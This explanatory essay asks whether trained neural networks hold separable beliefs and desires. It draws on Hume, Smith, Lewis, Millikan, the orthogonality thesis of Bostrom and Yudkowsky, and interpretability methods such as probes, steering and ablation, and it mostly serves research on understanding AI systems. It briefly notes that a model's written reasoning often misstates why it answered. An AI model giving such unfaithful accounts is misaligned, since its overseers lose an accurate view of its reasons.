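# Whether trained neural networks have separable beliefs and desires

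## What is the Humean picture, and what has it to do with minds that no argument can move?

When someone takes an umbrella to work on a dry morning, the ordinary explanation is that she believes it will rain later and wants to stay dry. If she lacked either the belief or the desire, she would have no reason to carry it. Philosophers call this kind of explanation the Humean picture, after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776). On this view, action needs both a belief and a desire, and neither kind of state requires the other, so any view of the world can go with any aim.

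A belief, in this sense, is a state that is supposed to match the world and should change with evidence. A desire is a state that moves its owner to make the world match it. "Desire" is broader here than in everyday speech and includes goals, values and preferences, even calm and high-minded ones.

The Humean picture has become common in writing about artificial intelligence. People who think a very intelligent machine might care about nothing that humans care about often explain in Hume's terms that it could know everything a human knows and still want something else. It is less clear whether this explanation fits today's leading AI systems. These are neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and they pick up facts and values together, largely from text that people wrote.

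Decision theory has a formula with the same two-part shape. An agent picks the action *a* that gives the highest value of

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

Here *w* ranges over the ways the world might be, P(*w*) is the probability the agent gives to each, and the utility function U assigns a number to how much the agent likes each outcome. Suppose the agent scores staying dry with empty hands at 10, carrying an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and getting soaked at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home is then worth 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of rain, so she should take the umbrella whenever *p* is above 0.2. A colleague who hates carrying things, and scores the umbrella at 3, should take it only when *p* is above 0.7. The two can agree completely about the weather and still choose differently, because the formula allows any P to be combined with any U.

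### Why a belief alone moves nobody

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reasoning can direct an existing impulse but cannot create one. He divided reasoning into demonstration, as in arithmetic, and the discovery of causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and learning that one thing causes another does not move a person who is indifferent to both. Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions", and held that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched has made no mistake of reason.

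Hume accepts that beliefs can change desires. He says that he may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and that the longing stops as soon as someone convinces him it is not. The same is true of anything he wants only as a means. In *Reason and Desire* (1988), the philosopher Smith borrows an example from Bernard Williams in which a man who wants a gin and tonic drinks from a glass without realizing that it holds gin and petrol. If someone corrects his belief, he will no longer want to drink from that glass, though he will still want a gin and tonic. The Humean picture therefore allows beliefs and desires to influence each other, but it rules out a belief that necessarily brings a desire with it when there is no other desire in the background.

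The standard modern defence is Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), which distinguishes beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs have to fit the world, while the world has to fit desires. Smith explains this metaphor by what each state tends to do. For any proposition *p*, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder perceives that *p* is false, whereas a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and dispose its holder to make *p* true. If the woman with the umbrella sees a clear sky all afternoon, she loses her belief about rain. If a cloudburst catches her without it, she still wants to be dry and looks for a doorway.

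From there Smith's argument has three steps, which Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, sets out in order to attack. Having a reason that motivates is, among other things, having a goal; having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit; and being in such a state is desiring. The last step needs the most support, because a single state might both have to fit the world and be one that the world must fit. Smith thinks such a state would be incoherent, because when its holder saw that *p* was false, it would have to fade and persist at once. Bromwich replies that a belief could fade on evidence against one thing while disposing its holder to bring about another.

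Smith also argues from ordinary life that depression can leave a person's view of what is worth doing intact while taking away all motivation to do it. Bromwich objects that Smith asserts this without showing it, and points to studies in which depressed people also think in distorted ways. The objection has some force against the example but does less damage to the Humean picture, which says only that neither belief nor desire necessitates the other. That can be true even if the two nearly always go together.

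Another worry is that the view may be trivially true. Smith uses "desire" to cover hopes, wishes and other "pro-attitudes". The lecturer remarks in MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the paper that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it. To make a substantial claim, the Humean has to tie desire to more than the fact that someone acted. Smith tries to do this with his test about perception.

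### The gap between "is" and "ought"

People often confuse this picture with another of Hume's famous claims. At the end of *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he complains that writers on morality move without warning from describing what is the case to telling the reader what ought to be. He asks them to explain how an "ought" could follow from statements so different from it, which seems to him inconceivable. His point is about inference, that descriptions of the world do not entail a conclusion about what anyone should do unless the premises also include an "ought", even an implicit one.

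The Humean picture is about what produces action, not about what logically follows from what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the general distinction between explaining an act and justifying it with the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and wishes to destroy them. His belief and desire explain the act, but they don't show that he ought to have done it.

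A person can also accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might hold that no "ought" follows from an "is", but reject the Humean picture because they think people know some moral truths directly and that to know one is to be motivated by it. Someone else might think that moral conclusions do follow from facts about suffering, but that a person could agree with every step of the deduction and still not care.

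Hume moved between the two topics within a few pages, which probably explains some of the confusion. He also came close there to asking a question about all minds. He wrote that to show that right and wrong bind "every rational mind", one must both point out the relations that make an act right and show that these relations necessarily move the will of any mind that grasps them. The second step is needed because someone might know what virtue requires and still not will it. He thought nobody could prove such a connection in advance of experience.

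### Yudkowsky's argument about all possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, reached a similar conclusion by a route that does not mention desire at all. His target in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) is the hope that some argument is so good that any mind whatever would have to accept it. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A mind is a physical system, and agreeing with an argument is a physical event in it. Say that a certain transistor puts out +3 volts at time T.
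2. What the system does at T follows, by ordinary causes, from its construction and from what has reached it, the argument included.
3. For any system that does one thing at T, it is possible to specify another that hears the same argument and does something else at T.
4. So for every argument there is at least one possible mind that hears it and does not agree.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at time T and sets its output to −3 volts. This breaks no law of physics, because the designers put him there. Someone who believes in a universally compelling argument has to suppose that something nobody built would stop him.

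He thinks the hope is appealing because people imagine a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness that sits above the program, reads it, and overrules the bad parts. But no such reader exists apart from the program: "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI." Removing every assumption a mind starts with, in search of a neutral judge, would leave something about as hard to persuade as a rock.

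The day before, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky had offered a supporting argument based on the number of possible minds. A trillion bits can specify up to two to the power of a trillion minds, so any claim of the form "all minds do X" has that many chances to be false. This argument is only suggestive, since some claims hold for every member of a set, however large. The conclusion rests mainly on the construction with the grey man. Someone could still refuse to call the altered system a mind, but that would make the claim that every mind accepts the argument true by definition, and useless for predicting what a machine will do.

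The conclusion is only that, for each argument, there is some mind it fails to persuade. This can be true even if no single mind resists every argument.

The same reasoning applies to matters of fact as well as to morality, and Yudkowsky makes this point with an example from probability. Someone draws four red balls and one white from a barrel. One reasoner uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, and gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Another follows the laws of probability just as strictly but starts from different assumptions and arrives at 2/7. The second answer makes sense if the reasoner is certain that the barrel began with six red and six white balls and that nobody puts any back, because two of the seven remaining balls would then be red.

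### Where desire comes in

So the claim that no argument compels every possible mind does not depend on Hume. But on its own, it does little to challenge what a believer in moral argument cares about. He can accept that the mind with the trapdoor is possible, call it broken, and say that he only meant minds that think well. His claim is then that every sufficiently *intelligent* mind will come to see that cruelty is wrong and will stop being cruel.

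A retreat of this kind is quite strong for factual arguments. A machine that does not learn from evidence will make bad predictions, and its plans will fail. If intelligence means skill at predicting and planning, then an intelligent mind will tend to accept good arguments about facts, at least where the facts bear on what it is trying to do.

According to the Humean picture, no such push exists for basic desires. An agent could accept that an animal is in pain, know exactly how the pain arises, correctly predict that people will call the treatment cruel, and still have no desire for it to stop. Its predictions need not be any worse, and it can plan as well as an agent that cares, though for different ends. If beliefs never necessarily bring desires with them, then no amount of true belief will supply the missing desire, not even the belief that the treatment is wrong. A philosopher who thinks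 that some moral beliefs motivate by themselves will reject this last claim.

Yudkowsky's trapdoor shows only that no argument can move some possible minds. The belief–desire split adds a reason to expect such minds among intelligent ones.

### Weak and strong orthogonality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the claim about clever minds as the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips.

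Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality", which some philosophers use for something more demanding. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the thesis requires only that such a man could still be a superb planner.

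Bostrom also admits exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He thinks the thesis does not presuppose Hume's theory, though the theory would support it by blocking the objection that enough intelligence brings beliefs which then bring motives.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky splits the idea into a weak claim and a much stronger one. Weak orthogonality is the claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal", which concerns only what is possible. Strong orthogonality adds that there is "no extra difficulty or complication" in the existence of an intelligent agent with a given goal, "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal", so the only difficulty that depends on the goal is working out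 how to reach it.

His illustration is an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty asking how many paperclips a given plan would yield and searching for plans with a high yield. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same, so the example does show that its planning would be no harder. It is less obvious that the example shows anything about how hard it would be to make such an agent, since the humans in the story already wanted wealth before the alien arrived.

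That difference matters for real machines. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that arguments about the space of possible minds establish only a "very weak thesis", that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation. Bostrom would not disagree, since he says in a footnote that the thesis does not make it practically easy to give a superintelligent agent some chosen goal, even for engineers who already know how to build the intelligence. The difficulty depends on how people build the agent.

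### What programmers write, and what training leaves behind

In 2008 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to write a machine's good intentions in explicitly. His argument about physical systems does not depend on this assumption, but the belief–desire split is much easier to picture in such a machine, with a file of facts in one place and a list of goals in another. A neural network's behavior comes from training instead of from explicitly written facts and goals.

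A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights or more. A language model first turns text into lists of numbers. Each of its many layers then multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function before passing them on. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. Activations depend on the input, while weights change only when someone trains the network further. At the end, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

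At the start the weights are random and the output is noise. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of text and scores each guess. The score, or loss, is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If *q* was 0.25 the loss is about 1.39, and if *q* rises to 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.69. The program then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would move the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

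new weight = old weight − *η* × (∂loss/∂weight)

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice engineers use refinements of this rule and repeat it a vast number of times.

Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Engineers may train it on examples of good answers. They may also let it produce its own answers, have people or other models score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Networks that learn to play games get their scores from the game. In all these cases, training usually changes the same weights that hold whatever the network has already learned.

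The people who build a language model specify its architecture, the loss and the update rule, and choose the data. They do not write entries stating that the Seine flows through Paris or that cruelty is bad. Sentences of both kinds appear in the training text, often in the same paragraph, and the training program treats them the same way, as tokens to predict.

The loss is a measurement that the training program makes from outside the network, not a goal written into it, and nothing computes it when a finished chatbot answers a question. Training towards a low loss produces weights that scored well, which leaves open whether those weights amount to wanting anything, let alone a low loss. Users can type an aim into the prompt, but that is more input text, and its effect on the answer depends on the weights.

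A trained network may still have separate places for beliefs and goals, because training regularly produces parts that nobody designed. Networks that learn to recognise photographs, for example, develop edge detectors in their early layers.

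## What would count as separable beliefs and desires in a network?

Edge detectors are easy to recognise because everyone agrees on what an edge is. It is harder to say what researchers would have to find in a network to show that its beliefs and desires are separate. The difficulty arises even with a thermostat. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70, in a thin sense of these words that does not require a mind.

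### Four tests

Suppose the thermostat heats harder the further the room falls below its setting. Someone who can see only the heater cannot tell a thermostat that reads 60 and is set to 70 from one that reads 55 and is set to 65. This evidence fails the attribution test, which requires it to fix one belief–desire pair. The same problem arises with people, since a woman who leaves her umbrella at home may expect a dry day or may not mind getting wet. Behaviour alone provably cannot settle such questions without further assumptions, but evidence can also come from inside the machine.

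Under the representation test, a belief and a desire are separable if different parts of the system, or different patterns of activity, carry them. The thermostat passes because its thermometer carries the temperature and its dial carries the target. A simpler thermostat might send the heater a single signal for "ten degrees too cold", and neither the temperature nor the target could be recovered from that signal alone. In a neural network, the belief and the desire would usually be carried by patterns across many activations, and two different patterns can share neurons.

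Under the intervention test, a belief and a desire are separable if someone can change either one without changing the other. In a thermostat, for example, turning the dial changes the target temperature but not the thermometer's reading. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if its belief had changed but its aim of helping had not. But when researchers gave the model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower, so they had probably changed something narrower than a belief.

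The learning test concerns what normally changes each state. Warm air should move the thermometer but not the dial. In a network, evidence should change beliefs but have little effect on desires, and training on aims should do the reverse.

In tests that use either intervention or learning, a researcher has to check whether the system's final goal has changed, because a new belief can change what the system wants only as a means. For example, a man stops wanting his drink when he learns that it contains petrol, but he still wants a gin and tonic, so the change doesn't show that his beliefs and desires are inseparable.

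A system can pass some of these tests and fail others, and how much that matters depends partly on what a belief is. Many philosophers think that believing something involves having a representation of it stored in the mind. Others think it means being disposed to act and react in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the second view with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer. It seems natural to say he has beliefs about tax deadlines even if nobody knows what is inside his head. On this second view, a network could have distinct beliefs and desires even if a search of its activations found no separate places for them.

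### Probes, steering and ablation

To build a probe for truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run the network on each one, and record the activations at some layer. They then fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, that uses the activations to sort the true statements from the false, and test it on statements they left out of the fitting. Chalmers gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes on its activations to detect whether a particular square held a black piece.

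A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't know her age from her bones. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with truth in the chosen statements, such as familiar phrasing.

To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers have to change its activations while it runs. In steering, they add a vector to the activations and watch how the behaviour changes. When researchers changed the Othello network's activations from the pattern for a black piece on e4 to the pattern for a white one, its moves became more suited to a board with a white piece there. Another team amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model kept bringing up the bridge.

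Ablation means taking something away. A layer's activations are a list of numbers *x*, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If *d* is a direction in that space with length 1, the reading on *d* is *x*·*d*: multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add up the results. To ablate *d*, researchers replace *x* with

*x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*

which brings the reading to zero. If the behaviour changes, the network was probably relying on that direction or on something close to it. If nothing changes, the direction may have been idle, or another part of the network may have held a copy. Large interventions of either kind can also push activations to values that never normally occur, and odd behaviour may then be a sign of damage.

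Even a clean result can leave open whether a direction carries a belief or a desire. Suppose that amplifying some direction makes an agent go looking for cats. It may now want cats, or it may have wanted them all along and now believe there is one nearby. Under Smith's test about perception, the activation behaves like a belief if it falls when the agent sees that there is no cat, and more like a desire if it stays high and the agent keeps searching.

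### When two directions overlap

How much the directions for truth and goodness overlap in real language models is an empirical question, but a small calculation shows what an overlap would mean. Let *t* and *g* be vectors of length 1 in the directions for truth and goodness. Their cosine is *t*·*g*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose it is 0.6.

A researcher who steers the network by adding 2*t* moves the reading on *t* by 2. She also moves the reading on *g* by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so if the network behaves differently she cannot tell which change was responsible. She can avoid this by first taking out of *t* the part that lies along *g*:

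*v* = *t* − 0.6*g*

*g*·*v* = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0

*t*·*v* = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

Moving along *v* changes the reading on *t* by 0.64 without changing the reading on *g*, so correlated directions can still be separable.

Because of the overlap, the researcher needs a longer step to change *t* without changing *g*. The vector *v* has length 0.8, so moving *t* by 2 takes a step of length 2.5 instead of 2. With a cosine of 0.99 she would need a step of about 14, which might well take the activations far outside their usual range. A step that changes *t* alone exists unless the cosine is 1 or −1.

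This holds for readings at one layer. Later layers do more than add things up, and they may mix the two quantities again, so the researcher still has to check what the network does. (The angle between *t* and *g* also has nothing directly to do with Bostrom's "orthogonal axes", which describe the range of possible agents.)

### States that do both jobs

The calculation rests on the assumption that beliefs and desires are separate states. Some philosophers think that a single state can be both, and J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires". Moral beliefs are the usual candidates, because an anti-Humean may hold that the belief that cruelty is wrong is already a motive to avoid it. Smith objected that such a state would have to fade and persist at the same time.

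*A State of Besire* (2021) argues that hope is a counterexample. If a novelist who has sold twenty copies of a self-published book hopes to win the Nobel Prize, his hope is groundless, though merely wanting the prize would not be. In this respect, evidence bears on hope as it does on belief. But hope can also survive evidence that would end a belief. An employee whose boss refuses him a raise will stop believing that he will get one, but may keep hoping until he sees his next pay cheque. It is coherent for hope to persist through strong evidence and fade when the evidence becomes conclusive.

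Smith also replies that every apparent besire is really a belief and a desire that could be separated. *A State of Besire* argues against this with the example of Vera and Alex, who each receive a lottery ticket. Both want to win and think it possible but unlikely. Alex daydreams about the money and looks forward to the draw, while Vera refuses to get her hopes up. Only Alex hopes to win, so hope must be more than this belief and this desire together.

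Even if that is right, hope may still be separable. *Beliefs, Desires, & Hybrids* sets a stricter standard, under which a hybrid state must not reduce to parts, one of which can change independently. If Alex learns that the organisers have cancelled the draw, he will lose his hope and his belief that he might win, but he will still want the money. So the belief part of hope seems able to disappear while the desire remains, whatever else hope includes.

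Simpler creatures offer a better case for states that both describe and direct. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses the example of a grocery list. When the list is used for shopping, it directs what goes into the bag, and the contents should come to match it. The same list can be used as an inventory to describe what is in the bag, in which case any mismatch means the list is wrong. She proposes that some representations describe and direct at the same time, and names them after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. In *A theory of representation to complement TEC* (2001), she holds that the most primitive representations do both.

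Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere this guides them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. We could equally well say that the magnet indicates where the safe water is or that it directs the bacterium there. The bacterium has no separate map that it could use for another purpose. A thermostat's signal for "ten degrees too cold" can also be read either way.

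It is less clear which representations do not both describe and direct. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's claim, combined with the core of teleosemantics, on which content depends on biological function, implies that every representation does both. A category that includes every representation would not help distinguish bacteria from people. Under a stricter condition proposed by Ward (2026), a directive state must help bring about an outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour, so that it can explain how a system reaches the same result in different circumstances.

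Ward's condition is useful for judging whether a direction in a network is a goal. There is little reason to call it one if amplifying it only ever makes a chatbot produce one stock refusal. The case is much stronger if amplifying it leads the chatbot to refuse in one conversation, ask questions in another and give a warning in a third, all in ways that prevent the same harm.

### Could wanting be a kind of believing?

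Another way to deny the split is to say that a rational person wants things exactly as much as she believes they would be good. In *Desire as belief*, Lewis (1999; first published 1988) imagines a university department choosing between two candidates. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy, and you vote for Meane because you believe this would be best, all things considered. A belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and a cold desire to hire the best candidate can move you too.

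He then tried to refute the rival view with mathematics. Put desires on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *G* be the proposition that *A* would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis says that for a rational agent

V(*A*) = C(*G*)

where V(*A*) is how much she wants *A* and C(*G*) is the probability she gives to *G*. Lewis adds a premise, which later authors call invariance: learning that *A* is true should not change how much she wants it. It follows that learning *A* should not change the probability of *G* either. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, sets out a simple case in which it does, and one can put numbers to it.

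Let *A* be the proposition that Meane gets the job and *G* the proposition that this would be good. You give a probability of 1/4 to each of the four ways in which *A* and *G* can be true or false. C(*G*) is then 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if you learned *A*. A reliable colleague then tells you that at least one of *A* and *G* is true. This rules out one of the four cases and raises the others to 1/3 each, so C(*G*) becomes 2/3. But if you now learned *A*, C(*G*) would drop to 1/2, and by the thesis your desire would drop with it, which violates invariance.

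Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, agree that one of the assumptions must be given up, but not that it must be the thesis. One could deny that evidence ever links *A* to *G*, by treating facts and values as independent and allowing only purely factual news, unlike the colleague's remark, which mixes the two. Or one could give up invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that invariance conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory that Lewis used. In that theory, a proposition's desirability usually measures how welcome the news of it would be, and something you already know is not news.

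Philosophers also disagree about what *G* means. Campbell argues that its probability must equal the probability that something good happens given *A*, in which case learning *A* cannot change it. Lewis had argued earlier that no proposition's probability can match a conditional probability in this way, though Campbell notes that this argument is controversial. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest that what "good" refers to may depend partly on the agent's state of mind, so that *G* changes when her probabilities do. Lewis had anticipated this way out but thought it too easy to be much of an achievement.

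The simple thesis has a plainer defect, which Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate with an example in which two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob, and saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. If the desirability of saving each is 0.95, the desirability of saving both should be about 1.9, but no probability is greater than 1. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that rational desire should equal expected goodness, which allows for degrees of good. He thinks Humeans and their opponents should both accept this.

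The outcome of this dispute matters little for networks. Lewis's argument concerns ideally rational agents, and Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a Humean can accept the thesis as a demand of rationality without taking belief and desire to be one state. Even if a network's aims closely follow what it represents as good, a researcher might still be able to change either one without changing the other.

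### Does a predicting brain need desires?

According to predictive processing, a theory in cognitive science, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors, either by revising its picture of the world or by acting to make its predictions come true. (A language model also learns by prediction, but it does not ordinarily act to make its predictions come true.) Since prediction seems to explain everything the brain does, many philosophers have concluded that the theory leaves no room for desires. Critics ask why a creature with such a brain wouldn't stay in a dark room, where nothing would surprise it.

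In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum think the answer depends on the version of the theory. In what they call the optimistic version, the brain keeps predicting good things, such as a full stomach, despite evidence to the contrary. Hunger in the dark room then produces prediction errors that the creature can remove only by leaving to eat. Clark defends a view of this kind, in which a desire is a prediction of what one would observe if one acted.

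Klein objects that these predictions must resist evidence to drive action, but must also give way when the creature learns, for example, that its water is contaminated. A rule with enough exceptions could handle the water, but the creature would need exceptions for nearly every situation it might meet. If it had separate desires, it could keep its beliefs open to evidence and come to prefer a different drink.

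In the other version, from 2015, the agent scores each plan by how much uncertainty it would remove and how close it would come to the agent's preferred outcomes. Three separate tables hold what the agent expects to observe in each state of the world, how its actions change that state, and its preferences. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world that is entirely blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. The agent therefore passes the learning test, and they conclude that it is a Humean creature.

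But a separate table is not enough. Sajid and colleagues had agents of this type learn to prefer whatever they observed most often. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it every night as his favourite dish. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Although these agents pass the representation test by storing beliefs and preferences in different places, they fail the learning test because the same observations push both in the same direction.

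### Reading beliefs and desires from the inside

Chalmers proposes looking directly for beliefs and desires in networks, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would use facts about a network's computation to list the network's beliefs and desires as it runs. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 would win, and then the goal of making that move. Roughly speaking, he expects to find standing beliefs and desires in the weights and active ones in the activations.

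The idea has a precedent in a 1974 thought experiment by Lewis, in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and what his words mean. Nobody knows a human brain that well, but engineers with access to a network can record all its weights and activations.

A list of active concepts would not be enough, because *kill* and *humans* might both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". The log also has to record which attitude the system takes, since believing that a war has begun is very different from wanting one. Chalmers does not require the network to have an architecture built around beliefs and desires, and he allows that these everyday categories may need replacing with more precise ones.

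Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of clue to what a state represents. Information concerns what causes the state, and use concerns what the state causes. Probes rely mainly on information, which suits beliefs about a game board quite well. Desire depends more on use. On the principle he cites, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true, so applying the principle requires knowing something about the system's beliefs first.

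A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its beliefs and desires. It sometimes includes statements of goals, but it is often inaccurate about why the model gave its answer, and it is likely to leave a good deal out.

Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals. Researchers train a truth probe on statements they already know to be true or false. To train a probe for desires, they would need cases in which they already knew what the network wanted, and the obvious way to find those is from its behavior.

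## Can behaviour alone show what a system believes and what it wants?

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who used to give their money to an anti-malaria charity. Each thought that research on making AI safe had a 0.001% chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. This made the research worth an expected 100,000 lives, which was less than the charity offered. Now both of them fund the research instead. April now thinks it has a 10% chance of working. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001%, but moral arguments about future generations have persuaded her that success would be worth 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research at an expected billion lives, so their donations are identical even though April changed a belief and Autumn changed a value.

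A further question might tell April and Autumn apart. If someone offered a method that was certain to work, April would value it at 10 billion lives and Autumn at 100 trillion. But even an observer who saw all of an agent's choices could not always work out what it believes and what it wants, because its beliefs and values can be changed together in a way that leaves every choice the same.

### Trading probability against value

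An action's expected utility depends on probabilities and utilities only through their products. If an agent thought some possibility twice as likely but cared half as much about what happened in it, the product would be the same.

Let *e* be any feature of the world, such as rain, and start with an agent who has probabilities P and utilities U. Double the weight of every world in which *e* holds. The weights now add up to 1 + P(*e*), so divide them all by this total, *Z*, to turn them back into probabilities. Then halve the utility of everything that happens in the worlds where *e* holds:

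P′(*w*) = 2P(*w*)/*Z* and U′(*a*, *w*) = U(*a*, *w*)/2 if *e* holds in *w*

P′(*w*) = P(*w*)/*Z* and U′(*a*, *w*) = U(*a*, *w*) if it does not

Either way, P′ × U′ equals P × U divided by *Z*. Adding up over all the worlds gives

EU′(*a*) = EU(*a*)/*Z*

Since *Z* is the same positive number for every action, the actions keep their order.

Suppose Ruth gives rain a probability of 0.25. She scores carrying an umbrella at 8 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, and going without one at 0 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry. Her expected score is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 6 = 6.5 with the umbrella and 0.75 × 8 = 6 without it, so she takes it. Helen has the same scores for dry days and half of Ruth's scores for rainy days, but she gives rain twice as much weight relative to dry weather. Her weights are therefore 0.5 for rain and 0.75 for a dry day, and dividing both by their sum, 1.25, gives probabilities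 of 0.4 and 0.6.

| | P(rain) | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, dry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, dry | Worth of umbrella | Worth of going without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.25 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Helen | 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

Helen takes the umbrella too. She would also make the same choices as Ruth about raincoats, taxis and any other option, as long as she cared half as much as Ruth about how each turned out in the rain.

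Other factors work as well as doubling. With a factor of 27, Helen would be 90% sure of rain and care a twenty-seventh as much as Ruth about what happened if it rained. An observer could attribute any probability of rain between 0 and 1 to either woman and find utilities that fit her behaviour. Similarly, according to *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, professional traders often deliberately model financial products as if losses were more likely than they are, because this makes the mathematics easier than putting their dislike of losses into the utilities.

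Watching the two women learn doesn't help either. Suppose both see a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Ruth's probability of rain rises from 25% to 40%, and Helen's from 40% to about 57%. Taking the umbrella is now worth 6.8 to Ruth, and going without it is worth 4.8. For Helen, the values are about 4.86 and 3.43. Helen's figures are still Ruth's divided by a constant, now 1.4.

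The trade between beliefs and values has to cover all the agent's values. A comment under the post about the billionaires gives the hypothetical example of a startup founder who would be more comfortable believing in a 90% chance of $1 billion than in a 10% chance of $9 billion. The expected profit is $900 million in both cases. But if evidence then favours success by two to one, the 10% becomes about 18% and the expected profit nearly doubles, whereas the 90% only becomes about 95%. The comfortable belief leads to bad decisions because the founder adjusted only the value of success. If he had also adjusted how much he valued money in the case of failure, his choices would have stayed right.

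### When the outcome has to mention the weather

Helen's utilities are possible only if the description of each outcome records whether it rained. If the outcome were just "arrives dry", which could happen with an umbrella in the rain or without one in sunshine, a utility function would have to give it the same number in both cases, so we couldn't halve its value for rainy days alone. Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of what an agent gets depends on the state of the world in which she gets it.

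The usual way of inferring beliefs from choices assumes that this does not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of choosing between a prize if a coin lands heads and the same prize if it lands tails. If you prefer to bet on heads, you presumably think heads is more likely, provided that you don't care how the coin lands for its own sake. Leonard Savage based his theory on bets like this. One of his axioms, State Neutrality, requires that learning the state of the world never changes which outcomes an agent prefers. If an agent's preferences satisfy this and his other axioms, his theorem yields a single probability function for the agent's beliefs.

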